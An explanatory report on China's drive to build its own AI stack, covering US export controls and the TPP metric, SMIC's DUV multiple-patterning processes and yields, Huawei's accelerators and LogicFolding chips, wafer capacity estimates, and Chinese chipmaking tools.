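# China's effort to build its own AI stack: chips, memory, software, smuggled hardware and the distillation of US models

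## The layers of an AI stack and why China wants its own

An AI stack is everything needed to train and use a large AI model: chip design software, chipmaking machines, factories, memory, processors, clusters of linked processors, programming software and data. No country makes all of it at the highest level. The most advanced parts come from a small group of companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Since 2018 the US government has increasingly restricted what those companies may sell to China, and China is trying to build its own version of every layer.

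Chinese companies now make something at each layer of the stack, but their products vary in quality, in how much the companies can produce, and in how much foreign technology they contain.

### Training and inference

A large language model is a file of numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. Training sets those numbers. The developer feeds the model text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model predicts the next token, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and this repeats over trillions of tokens. Nearly all of this work is multiplying large grids of numbers and adding up the results, so developers use accelerators, which are processors built for that arithmetic. Inference is running the trained model, which generates its answer to a question one token at a time.

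Training and inference strain hardware in different ways. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, ties up thousands of accelerators for weeks or months, and they have to exchange results constantly. Inference splits into many small jobs, each on one or a few chips, and memory speed often limits it because the chip has to read the model's parameters afresh for every token. A model with 30 billion parameters at 16 bits each fills 60 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, the accelerator that most comparisons use as their baseline, reads about 3,350 gigabytes a second from its memory, so it can give a single user at most about 56 tokens a second, however fast its arithmetic. Operators get more from each read by serving many users at once. A chip with weak arithmetic and good memory can therefore be decent for inference even if it is a poor choice for training.

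### What each layer does and who supplies it

The first step in making a chip is design. Engineers describe what the chip should do in a kind of code, and electronic design automation (EDA) software turns that description into a physical layout and checks that it will work before anyone pays to make it. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, too many to lay out by hand. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, dominate the EDA market along with Siemens EDA, the US-based arm of a German group.

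A factory then builds the design in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. Machines deposit a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it and etch the pattern into the film, repeating the sequence for hundreds of steps. The projection step, lithography, largely determines how small the circuits can be. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and the newest use extreme ultraviolet (EUV), which has a far shorter wavelength. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, according to the components distributor IBS Electronics, which also reports that US lawmakers called advanced lithography a "chokepoint" in a letter. ASML also leads in DUV, ahead of Nikon and Canon of Japan. For the other steps, chipmakers buy mostly from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Japanese companies also supply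 most of the light-sensitive coatings.

Few companies can run such machines well enough to make the best chips, and TSMC of Taiwan is far ahead of the rest. It makes the H100 and most other leading accelerators for companies that design chips but own no factories. The industry ranks manufacturing generations by process node, named in nanometres (7 nm, 5 nm). The names no longer match any physical dimension, but a smaller number still means denser circuits. A factory is also judged by its yield, the share of dies (individual chips cut from a wafer) that work. A factory with inferior machines may still be able to make an advanced chip, but it would have to throw away many of the dies.

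High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies with thousands of connections running through it, sits beside the processor. SK Hynix of South Korea leads in HBM, followed by Samsung, also South Korean, and the American firm Micron. Advanced packaging, a separate specialty that TSMC also dominates, joins the stacks to the processor by mounting both on a shared base with much finer wiring than a circuit board allows.

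Nvidia makes most finished accelerators. AMD is a distant second among companies that sell to any buyer, and Google makes its own. A cluster connects thousands of accelerators, and Nvidia is also strong in the technology that links them, through NVLink, its fast connection between neighbouring chips, and the InfiniBand networks that link whole racks. Researchers program the chips using a layer of software above the hardware. Nvidia's platform, CUDA, dates from 2007, and a great deal of AI code is written for it. Moving to another company's chip means rewriting or re-tuning that code, which gives buyers a reason to choose Nvidia even when a rival's chip is fast enough.

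Data differs from the other layers because no foreign company controls it. Developers gather text, code and images from the web, license some and pay people to write more. They can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a practice called distillation, which makes the stronger model's owner a supplier of data, with or without its consent.

A single AI chip can depend on suppliers in several countries. A company in Shanghai can design a good accelerator and still need American software to lay out its circuits, a Dutch lithography machine to print them and Korean memory to supply the chip with data.

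### Total processing performance

The US export rules need a single number to separate the chips they restrict from those they leave alone. That number is total processing performance (TPP), and Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) defines it as

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The factor of 2 is there because the industry counts each step as two operations, so a manufacturer's published speed normally already includes the doubling. Bit length is the number of bits used to represent each number being multiplied.

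The H100's published speed is about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the main threshold of 4,800. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high, which relies on a shortcut for grids that are half zeros, but the rule ignores that shortcut. At 8 bits the H100 runs twice as fast on numbers half as long, so its TPP is the same. The rule includes bit length so that a company can't get below the threshold by quoting its chip's speed at a different precision.

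A chip designer could still split one large processor into several small ones, each with a TPP below 4,800, and sell them in bulk. BIS therefore added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 falls under the strictest control if its density is 5.92 or more, and a middle tier covers chips with somewhat lower densities.

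Nvidia's H20, a cut-down H100 for the Chinese market, shows how closely a company can design a chip to export-control thresholds. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which one branch of the middle tier begins. The chip's area is 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 at which the other branch begins. TPP doesn't measure memory speed, the links between chips or software quality. The H20 kept fast memory, so it was still worth buying for inference even with about 15% of the H100's TPP.

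### The US controls

Before 2018, US policy let companies throughout the supply chain sell a wide range of products in China. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how the first Trump administration then targeted particular companies. The administration added Huawei and others to the Entity List, a BIS register of foreign organisations. Exports to listed organisations need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. In 2020 the administration also extended US jurisdiction to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American tools. From 2022 the controls applied to China as a whole.

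- 7 October 2022: BIS required licences for advanced AI chips, for computers containing them and for certain chipmaking machines. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* describes the intention as cutting China off from high-end chips, equipment and know-how together.
- 17 October 2023: BIS rewrote the chip thresholds around TPP and density. The 2022 test had also depended on the speed of the link between chips, and Nvidia had slowed that link to produce the A800 and H800, which it could then sell in China legally. The new rule caught both. It also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, to hinder resale.
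- December 2024: BIS restricted HBM and more types of chipmaking equipment, and put 140 more Chinese organisations on the Entity List.
- 15 January 2025: In the Federal Register (2025), BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 partners could buy freely, most countries faced a cap on computing power, and China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of denial.
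- May 2025: The second Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- January 2026: BIS moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review, and the president put a 25% tariff on them, as Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains.
- 31 May 2026: BIS confirmed that a sale to any company with a Chinese ultimate parent needs a licence, wherever the subsidiary sits, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).
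- 19 November 2026: A rule took effect on foreign data centres that rent Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s; it also formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out.

BIS justified the 2023 rule on military grounds, saying that advanced chips train AI models that help to design weapons and run surveillance. Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, testified that the lack of advanced chips is "the central bottleneck" keeping China from overtaking the United States in AI. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, an advocacy piece, quotes him and cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that put 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity under US control and 14% under China's.

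US controls have never covered the whole chain. According to the Congressional Research Service, China still had access in September 2025 to some advanced chips under licence, some equipment, technology for older process nodes, materials, open-source software, computing power rented from third parties, and training for Chinese staff. Washington has also both tightened and loosened the controls. In 2025, it required Nvidia to get a licence to sell the H20 to China, then approved sales in return for a share of the proceeds. BIS also told makers of EDA software that they needed licences for China, then dropped the requirement in July after Beijing agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for US companies. A Chinese company planning a data centre three years ahead can't know which American products it will be able to buy, so it has a reason to look for a domestic supplier even when the rules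 are loose.

### What China's government says it wants

China's state programmes to build a domestic chip industry date back to the 1990s, but the early ones had modest results. In 2014 the government issued a national semiconductor policy that aimed, according to the Congressional Research Service, to build a world-leading industry in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030. Made in China 2025 followed in May 2015. *The Complete Timeline of US-China Technology Decoupling* describes it as a strategy for global leadership in ten advanced sectors, with next-generation information technology listed first. The strategy called for 40% of core components and basic materials to come from domestic sources by 2020, and 70% by 2025.

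The state backed the policy with money through the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, which started in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan. A second fund followed in 2019 with 204 billion, and a third in May 2024 with 344 billion (roughly 47 billion US dollars), about as much as the first two combined. The funds, whose shareholders include the finance ministry and state-owned companies and banks, buy stakes in chipmakers and their suppliers. Their totals are a poor measure of overall support. They can overstate it because they count capital committed rather than money factories have received, and can understate it because they leave out local government funds, tax relief and cheap loans.

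China's method for becoming self-reliant was to buy from foreign companies and learn from them before replacing them. According to the Congressional Research Service, China used state finance and other policies to encourage selected commercial ties with foreign companies across the supply chain. It also used its antitrust reviews. The conditions it set for Nvidia in 2020 oblige the company to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors.

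China sets out its current aims in the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, which the National People's Congress adopted on 12 March 2026, according to China Briefing. The Communist Party's proposals for the plan, released the previous October, promised "extraordinary measures" to make China self-reliant in semiconductors and five other sectors. Trivium China's *Beijing vows “extraordinary measures” for tech self-sufficiency* (2025) said nobody yet knew what the phrase meant, but expected a much more aggressive push to replace foreign technology. The final plan kept the phrase, which EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* translates as "unconventional measures".

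The plan covers the stack almost layer by layer. The state will perfect older process nodes, improve advanced ones and speed up work on manufacturing equipment, materials and components. It will develop high-performance processors, high-density memory, AI chips and the basic software to run on them. It will also study whether to build "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing clusters" and assemble training data sets. Hardware and software are to form an "independent, controllable" ecosystem. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* notes that the plan is the first major national policy document to mention artificial general intelligence explicitly, in a cautious phrase about exploring paths towards it.

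The planners give security as one reason, describing protectionism as rising and "hegemony and power politics" as a growing threat. They also want new sources of economic growth, and they treat AI and chips as industries in which China should lead or share the lead. By their reasoning, the policy would have a purpose even if the United States lifted every restriction.

Some of the plan's measures support supply, such as larger tax deductions for research and easier stock-market listings for technology companies. The measures that support demand may matter more. The government will buy more home-grown technology and improve its support for the first units and first batches of new domestic products. The plan also calls for total research spending to grow by more than 7% a year after inflation, which would make it at least 40% higher in 2030 than in 2025. That target is a forecast and isn't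 binding. None of the plan's 20 headline indicators measures chips, so it has no equivalent of the 70% target in Made in China 2025.

Weak demand at home used to hold back Chinese makers of more advanced chips and chipmaking tools. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes Chinese customers' take-up of these products before the export controls as "relatively anemic". A company that can buy the best machine in the world has little reason to help a local supplier debug a worse one. According to CSIS, the controls gave companies a reason, and they shifted markedly towards domestic sources. CSIS admits that there are no comprehensive data on the pace of the shift, so it relies on scattered indicators. Caixin Global (2025), reporting from inside China, similarly describes a drive for self-reliance that intensified after the US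 restrictions of 2018.

China's ambition to build its own stack predates the US export controls, but the controls gave Chinese buyers a reason to share it. American policymakers disagree about whether to sell China more chips. Supporters argue that sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on US suppliers and that restrictions only speed up the development of replacements. Opponents answer that Beijing will replace foreign chips as soon as it can regardless, so sales merely fill the gap while its own industry catches up. Which side is right depends on how free Chinese companies are to choose their chips. If they buy whatever works best, American sales take customers away from domestic chipmakers, but if the state reserves part of the market for domestic chips, those sales mostly add to China's total supply.

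### Three meanings of "self-sufficient"

Claims about China's progress often slide between three different standards.

The easiest standard of self-sufficiency to meet is market share, meaning that most of the accelerators sold in China come from Chinese companies. Analysts can estimate it from shipments. But the share can rise without any improvement in Chinese chips if Washington blocks foreign competitors' chips or Beijing discourages customers from buying them. A chip also counts as Chinese even if its processor die came from Taiwan and its memory from South Korea.

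A fully Chinese supply chain is much harder to achieve, since it includes the machines, materials, design software and memory as well as the chip. No country, including the United States, has a fully domestic one for advanced chips. Yet a country could meet this standard and gain little, for example by making chips with fifteen-year-old designs on an entirely domestic production line.

The remaining standard is whether domestic output is enough to train frontier models, which depends on both the number of chips and their performance. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, a threshold US rules have used to identify the largest models, would need about 32,500 H100s to finish in 90 days. This assumes that each chip spends 40% of its time on useful arithmetic, a fairly ordinary rate, and so performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. With chips of a third the TPP, the number rises to nearly 98,000,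 and more in practice, because larger clusters lose more time to communication and breakdowns. These figures cover one run by one developer and exclude the chips needed for experiments and for serving customers.

China's official goals cover all three. The 2015 target of 70% was for the share of components from domestic sources, the 2014 policy aimed at the whole supply chain, and the clusters in the current plan are for frontier training. Chinese developers also train on Nvidia chips that they have bought, rented abroad or, in some cases, allegedly obtained from smugglers. A strong Chinese model is therefore evidence of self-sufficiency only if the chips used to train it are known.

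## Making advanced processors without the newest lithography machines

China has plenty of accelerator designs but few places to make them. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, July 2026) describes 15 companies competing for the limited 7 nm lines of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and calls this a more immediate constraint than design ability. SMIC can't buy EUV machines, so it makes its most advanced chips with ASML's older DUV machines, which takes many more steps. The number of good accelerator dies China gets depends on how well SMIC controls those steps and how many wafers it can process.

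### Printing one layer in several passes

The finest repeating pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly

$$\text{minimum pitch} = 2k_1\frac{\lambda}{\text{NA}}$$

Pitch is the distance from the centre of one line to the centre of the next, and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k₁ covers everything else. Engineers can lower it with better masks and light sources, but never below 0.25. The best DUV machines use 193 nm light and reach an NA of 1.35 by putting water between the lens and the wafer. With k₁ at 0.28, their finest pitch is about 80 nm. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, so a machine with an NA of 0.33 can print a pitch of about 33 nm even with k₁ at 0.4, which is much easier to achieve.

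The lowest layers of a 7 nm chip need pitches of about 40 nm. Factories without EUV get there by multiple patterning, which builds up one layer of the chip over several rounds of exposure, coating and etching. The simplest version divides the lines between two masks and prints the second set in the gaps left by the first, which only works if the machine lines up the two exposures to within a few nanometres. For the tightest layers, factories prefer self-aligned double patterning, in which the thickness of a film sets the spacing:

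1. Print lines 80 nm apart and etch them into a temporary layer.
2. Coat the wafer with a thin film that covers the tops and sides of the lines evenly.
3. Etch straight down until the film remains only on the sides.
4. Dissolve the original lines. Each one leaves two thin walls, so there are now twice as many lines, 40 nm apart.
5. Etch through the gaps between the walls to transfer the pattern to the layer below.
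6. Expose the wafer again, with one or more "cut" masks, to remove the stretches of line that the circuit doesn't need.

Quadruple patterning runs steps 2 to 4 twice, using the walls from the first pass as the lines for the second. This divides the original pitch by four.

Measurements of SMIC's chips fit this sequence closely. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) examines a cross-section of the Kirin 9030, a phone processor that SMIC makes for Huawei with its newest process, N+3. Several of the middle wiring layers have a pitch of 80 to 82 nm, which DUV can print in one exposure. Two of the lower layers have pitches of 38 and 40 nm, consistent with double patterning. The lowest wiring layer has a pitch of 32.5 nm, and the fins (the ridges of silicon that carry current through each transistor) are about 32 nm apart. Both are consistent with quadruple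 patterning, which for the fins would start from lines 128 nm apart.

Each extra round of patterning slows production and adds chances for defects. If a layer needs one exposure for the lines and two for the cuts, the scanner makes three passes where an EUV machine might make one, so it finishes a third as many wafers. The additional coating and etching steps occupy other machines, and each wafer spends longer in the factory. Each step can also leave a particle, a misplaced cut or a line of the wrong width. If a single step spoils one die in a thousand, a hundred more steps spoil nearly 10% of the dies. Multiple patterning is an established technique, and TSMC made its first 7 nm chips with DUV, but it moved to EUV as the pitches shrank, while SMIC has to add passes.

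### How far SMIC has got

SMIC publishes no roadmap for these processes, so most of what outsiders know comes from taking apart Huawei's phones. In 2023 the analysis firm TechInsights found SMIC's 7 nm process, N+2, in the Kirin 9000s chip. After months of speculation about whether SMIC had reached 5 nm, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified N+3 in the Kirin 9030. N+3 was denser than N+2 but still "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

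In a June 2026 teardown, Ahmad and Wagner calculate a density of 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre for N+3, against 107.7 million for TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process that does use EUV. They put a hypothetical successor to N+3 at 137.8 million, which they consider level with TSMC's 5 nm. N+3 is therefore about 18% less dense than a process TSMC has mass-produced since 2020. That makes "5 nm class" a generous label, and Ahmad and Wagner instead call N+3 third-generation 7 nm.

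Finer lines account for only part of SMIC's gain in density. SMIC also places electrical contacts directly above the working part of the transistor, which TSMC's N6 doesn't do, and leaves less empty space between neighbouring cells. These methods can give it density comparable to an EUV process, but its chips use more power. The Kirin 9030's fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work on 1 watt. Part of that difference comes from Apple's better core designs rather than its newer TSMC process. In a data centre, chips made on a less efficient process use more electricity and give off more heat for the same calculation.

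Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC could still reach 5 nm density by making its cells shorter, which would require quadruple patterning for at least one more wiring layer. They think it could then move the power wiring to the back of the wafer. They expect each step to take longer, cost more and leave less margin for error than the move from N+2 to N+3. SMIC has not announced plans for either step.

### From wafers to working dies

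Defects hurt large chips far more than small ones. If fatal defects land at random, the share of dies without any is

$$\text{yield} = e^{-AD}$$

where A is the die's area in square centimetres and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. AD is then the average number of defects on a die, and the formula gives the chance that a particular die has none.

Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator contains two dies of about 665 mm² (roughly 6.6 cm²) each, according to the research group Epoch AI. With 0.1 defects per cm², the yield for each die is e^(−0.66), or about 52%. With 0.2 defects per cm², it is e^(−1.32), or about 27%. The same defect rates reduce the yield of a phone chip much less because the chip is smaller.

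| Die | Area (cm²) | Yield at 0.1 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.2 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030 (phone) | 1.4 | 87% | 76% |
| Ascend 950 (accelerator) | 4.0 | 67% | 45% |
| Ascend 910C (accelerator) | 6.6 | 52% | 27% |

A larger die is more likely to contain a defect, so SMIC can supply millions of good phone chips even though most large accelerator dies made with the same process are defective. This gives Huawei a reason to make its dies smaller, which it did for the Ascend 950, the successor to the 910C. Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason for the change. A standard 300 mm wafer holds about 80 of the 910C's dies or 140 of the 950's. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 21 of the 910C's dies would be good, compared with more than 60 of the 950's. Both accelerators use two dies, so one wafer provides enough for about 11 of the older chip or more than 30 of the newer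 one, although each newer chip has less silicon for computing.

The formula is a simplification. Defects cluster on real wafers, which leaves more dies undamaged than the formula predicts. Designers also include spare cores so that they can switch off a damaged one and still sell the chip.

SMIC doesn't publish its yields. The most specific figure for AI chips is a Morgan Stanley forecast that yields on the dies SMIC makes for Huawei would be 30% by the end of 2025. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* took the figure from a snippet of the bank's report posted on social media. The forecast is believable because, for a die of 6.6 square centimetres, it implies about 0.18 defects per square centimetre. A Korean press report, reposted on SemiWiki's *China's largest foundry SMIC to start full-scale 5nm operation next year*, also expected a yield of about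 30% for SMIC's 5 nm process, and a price 50% above TSMC's.

An anonymous account on the Chinese network Weibo claimed a much higher yield of 60 to 70% at 5 nm, though Wccftech noted that others rejected this outright. The claim might not contradict the low figures, because yield depends on die size. On a die the size of the Kirin 9030, a yield of 60 to 70% means 0.25 to 0.36 defects per square centimetre, and the same process would yield only 9 to 19% on a die the size of the 910C's. A yield figure is therefore of little use for judging AI chip production unless the die size is also known. In March 2026, Reuters was still reporting that analysts considered SMIC's 7 nm yields weak, but it gave no number.

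### The dies TSMC made for Huawei

Many of the dies in Huawei's accelerators came from TSMC rather than SMIC. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of US rules, but in October 2024 analysts at TechInsights opened an Ascend 910B, then Huawei's main AI processor, and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC told the US government about the die. It suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the cryptocurrency-mining company Bitmain, after finding that a chip it had made for Sophgo matched the die. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

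By then Huawei had a large stock. CSIS, citing government sources, reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of the dies. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, put the number at almost three million. At two dies per chip, these estimates would be enough for between 1 and 1.5 million Ascend 910Cs, before packaging losses.

The dies Huawei got through Sophgo covered much of its output in 2024 and 2025. According to estimates from the research company SemiAnalysis, reported by Tom's Hardware, Huawei would have run out of dies by the second half of 2025 if SMIC hadn't begun to increase production in the third quarter of 2024. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to supply Huawei with up to 1.2 million dies in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, SMIC would need five to seven months to supply as many dies as Huawei got through Sophgo.

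There is no public count of how many of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips use dies from Taiwan's TSMC and how many use dies from China's SMIC. Epoch AI says many of the dies reportedly came from TSMC, and it expects the Ascend 950 to depend far more on SMIC. Huawei's sales up to 2025 are therefore weak evidence of what Chinese factories can make, and its output of the 950 is better evidence.

### How many wafers China can process

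Estimates of China's advanced capacity differ by a factor of two or more. SemiAnalysis put SMIC's capacity for 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this estimate conservative. According to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), Nikkei's sources said in February 2026 that the whole country was producing fewer than 20,000 wafers at 7 and 5 nm and aimed to reach 100,000 within one to two years.

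The bank UBS estimated 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month for 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* interprets that figure as including 22 and 28 nm lines. If so, considerably fewer wafers would be 7 nm, which would support Nikkei's estimate over SemiAnalysis's.

Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as capacity. Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, told investors in early 2026 that the company had bought some key equipment in advance but might not yet have the supporting machines, so some of that equipment might not go into production that year. An analyst who counts machine purchases would therefore get a higher total than one who counts finished wafers.

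Even the high estimate of 60,000 wafers a month would be only about an eighth of SMIC's total capacity. In the second quarter of 2026 that capacity was equivalent to 1.1 million 8-inch wafers a month, or about 490,000 of the larger 12-inch wafers on which it makes advanced chips. TrendForce reported that SMIC's factories ran at 93.7% of capacity that quarter. SMIC keeps about 5% back for research, so it can't produce many more AI chips by filling idle lines.

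SMIC also has to divide its advanced wafers among customers. Huawei needs them for phones as well as accelerators, and Tom's Hardware notes that if Cambricon, another Chinese accelerator designer, gets more, SMIC has to adjust its commitments to other customers. Demand is well ahead of supply. Huawei recently raised the price of one version of the Ascend 950 by 60% and told customers that components were scarce, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Components include memory as well as processor dies, so the increase can't be attributed to SMIC alone.

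Huawei has been developing other sources of chips so that it doesn't have to wait for capacity at SMIC. According to TrendForce (2025), the Financial Times reported that one factory dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would start production by the end of 2025 and two more in 2026. At full output, the three could make more than SMIC's comparable lines were making at the time. Nikkei's sources described other companies linked to Huawei in southern China, including PengXinWei, which runs pilot lines and does research for Huawei, and Dongguan Guangmao Technologies, which aims to make chips more advanced than 10 nm. These reports rely on unnamed sources and describe plans. No teardown comparable to those of SMIC's chips has yet shown what these factories can make.

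The evidence for another producer, Hua Hong, is somewhat better. In March 2026, four people told Reuters that its contract manufacturing arm, Huali, was preparing a 7 nm process at a Shanghai plant that had previously made 22 and 28 nm chips. Three of them said that Huawei was helping. Dawn's *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026), which carries the report, gives the initial goal as a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. The Chinese accelerator designer Biren, which lost access to TSMC after the US blacklisted it in 2023, was already using the line for prototypes. Hua Hong didn't comment, and Reuters couldn't establish how it had acquired the process.

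Ahmad and Wagner's later explanation is that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Huali on government orders. If so, Huali doesn't have to develop 7 nm from scratch, and US controls aimed at SMIC alone will be less effective. In September, *Hua Hong Grace completes Huali Micoelectronics acquisition, state parent raises stake* (Chen, 2026) reported that Hua Hong's listed company had completed the share issue for its purchase of 97.5% of Huali. That confirms the ownership but not that Huali is producing 7 nm chips. Even if it is, a few thousand wafers a month would add little to SMIC's capacity.

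Beijing's longer-term ambitions are much larger, and some of Nikkei's sources spoke of adding 500,000 wafers a month by 2030. By comparison, TSMC is expected to reach 100,000 a month at 2 nm, according to TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026). Nikkei doubted whether China could expand that much without better access to foreign equipment.

US export controls are meanwhile sending more customers to SMIC and Huali. The November 2026 BIS rule on rented computing also tightened the requirements for factories and packaging companies that make advanced chips. Several Chinese designers responded by stressing their domestic suppliers, and Biren said it had already replaced the relevant foreign components and services. An industry analyst quoted in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* said that even companies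 with enough orders may have to reconsider how much manufacturing capacity they can get, and when.

### LogicFolding and the Tau scaling law

On 25 May 2026, Huawei's semiconductor chief, He Tingbo, presented what the company calls the Tau scaling law at an engineering conference in Shanghai. Chipmakers have traditionally improved their products by shrinking transistors. According to Huawei's statement in Fierce Network's *Huawei presents Tau Scaling Law for transistor density and system performance* (2026), she proposed reducing delay instead, represented by the Greek letter τ. This includes the time a transistor takes to switch and the time a signal takes to travel between chips. The Tau scaling law is a design principle rather than a law of nature, and other companies already apply it under other names. In *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law*, an analysis for TechInsights, Hutcheson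 (2026) concluded that "there's little new here".

Ahmad and Wagner explain that Huawei's LogicFolding technique would split a single block of logic, such as a processor core, between two or more dies and bond them face to face with very fine connections. Signals that used to travel sideways across the core would instead travel a short distance vertically. Shorter wires need less power and fewer amplifiers, so the core can run faster with the same transistors.

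Huawei says this will give it the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. Fortune (2026) noted that mass production of such chips would defy the industry consensus that anything at 5 nm or beyond needs EUV. However, Huawei calculates density differently, dividing the number of transistors in all the layers by the package's footprint, so adding a layer raises the density even if no transistor gets smaller. Ahmad and Wagner applied the same method to AMD's MI450X accelerator and got 460 million transistors per square millimetre in 2026, compared with 295 million on Huawei's roadmap for 2031.

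Huawei quickly followed with a product, launching the Kirin 9050 Pro in a folding phone on 7 September 2026. Caixin's *Huawei Unveils First Mass-Produced Logic-Folding Chip in New Tri-Fold Phone* (2026) describes it as the company's first mass-produced chip of this design. According to Huawei figures reported by TechNode (2026), the chip has 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million, and a top speed of 3.1 GHz.

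The chip that shipped looks more modest than the one Huawei described. The analysis group Kurnal Insights published photographs of its two dies, each 120.65 mm². One does the main computing and the other holds memory caches, according to 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal. *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026) also describes the lower die as mostly cache and input-output circuits. The design resembles AMD's 3D V-Cache, which stacks memory on a processor, as Bùi notes in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*. Some logic may still be split between the dies, but the published images don't show a processor core split across both.

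The chip is still a real improvement. Huawei reports that, at equal performance, its graphics processor uses 58% less power than its predecessor's, and its fast CPU cores use 41% less. Some of the graphics saving probably comes from doubling the number of computing units, which can then run more slowly. The research firm Bernstein estimated that the chip cut Huawei's lag behind Apple from about four years to three, but warned that yield and heat remain problems for mass production. Qualcomm's reported decision to license the patents also suggests that they have some value outside China.

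The cheapest phone in Huawei's October range uses the Kirin 9030, which Huawei was selling months before it announced the Tau law and which Ahmad and Wagner found to be an ordinary flat chip. This contradicts Chu's (2026) claim, in *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*, that every phone in the range has a chip based on the law. Only the top models have the 9050 Pro, whose successor was still in testing in mid-October, according to 雷峰网's *首款韬定律逻辑折叠芯片量产，麒麟9050让华为旗舰手机玩出什么新花样？*.

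Stacking does little to ease the wafer shortage. The 9050 Pro needs about 241 mm² of silicon, against roughly 140 mm² for the Kirin 9030. Huawei's figure of 238 million transistors per square millimetre counts both dies over the area of one. Per square millimetre of silicon, the density is 119 million, lower than the 155 million Huawei reports for the older flat chip. One of the dies can be made on an older process, reportedly N+2, but that still uses SMIC's 7 nm capacity. Stacking doesn't necessarily improve yield either. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, each die has a 79% chance of being good, but if Huawei bonds the dies before testing them, only 62% of the pairs will work, the same as for a single flat die of the combined area. Accelerators would be even harder to stack because they give off hundreds of watts, and the heat from both layers has to be removed.

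## The machines, materials and design software behind the factories

China can expand its advanced production only as fast as it can equip its factories, and most of the equipment is still foreign. Domestic machines made up 35% of Chinese chip factories' equipment purchases in 2025, according to industry association figures in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). That was up from about 10% three years earlier and above the government's 30% target. China also relies on foreign companies for most of its advanced photoresist and chip design software.

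### Chinese toolmakers by function

The domestic share varies widely with the job the machine does.

| Function | Main Chinese suppliers | Domestic share, 2025 | Foreign suppliers still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | SMEE, Yuliangsheng, Aishengna | 18% | ASML, Nikon, Canon |
| Etching | AMEC, NAURA, SiCarrier | over 40% | Lam Research, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron |
| Deposition | NAURA, Piotech, SiCarrier | over 40% | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron |
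| Ion implantation | Kingstone, NAURA | – | Applied Materials, Axcelis |
| Inspection and measurement | Skyverse, SiCarrier | 25% | KLA, Applied Materials |

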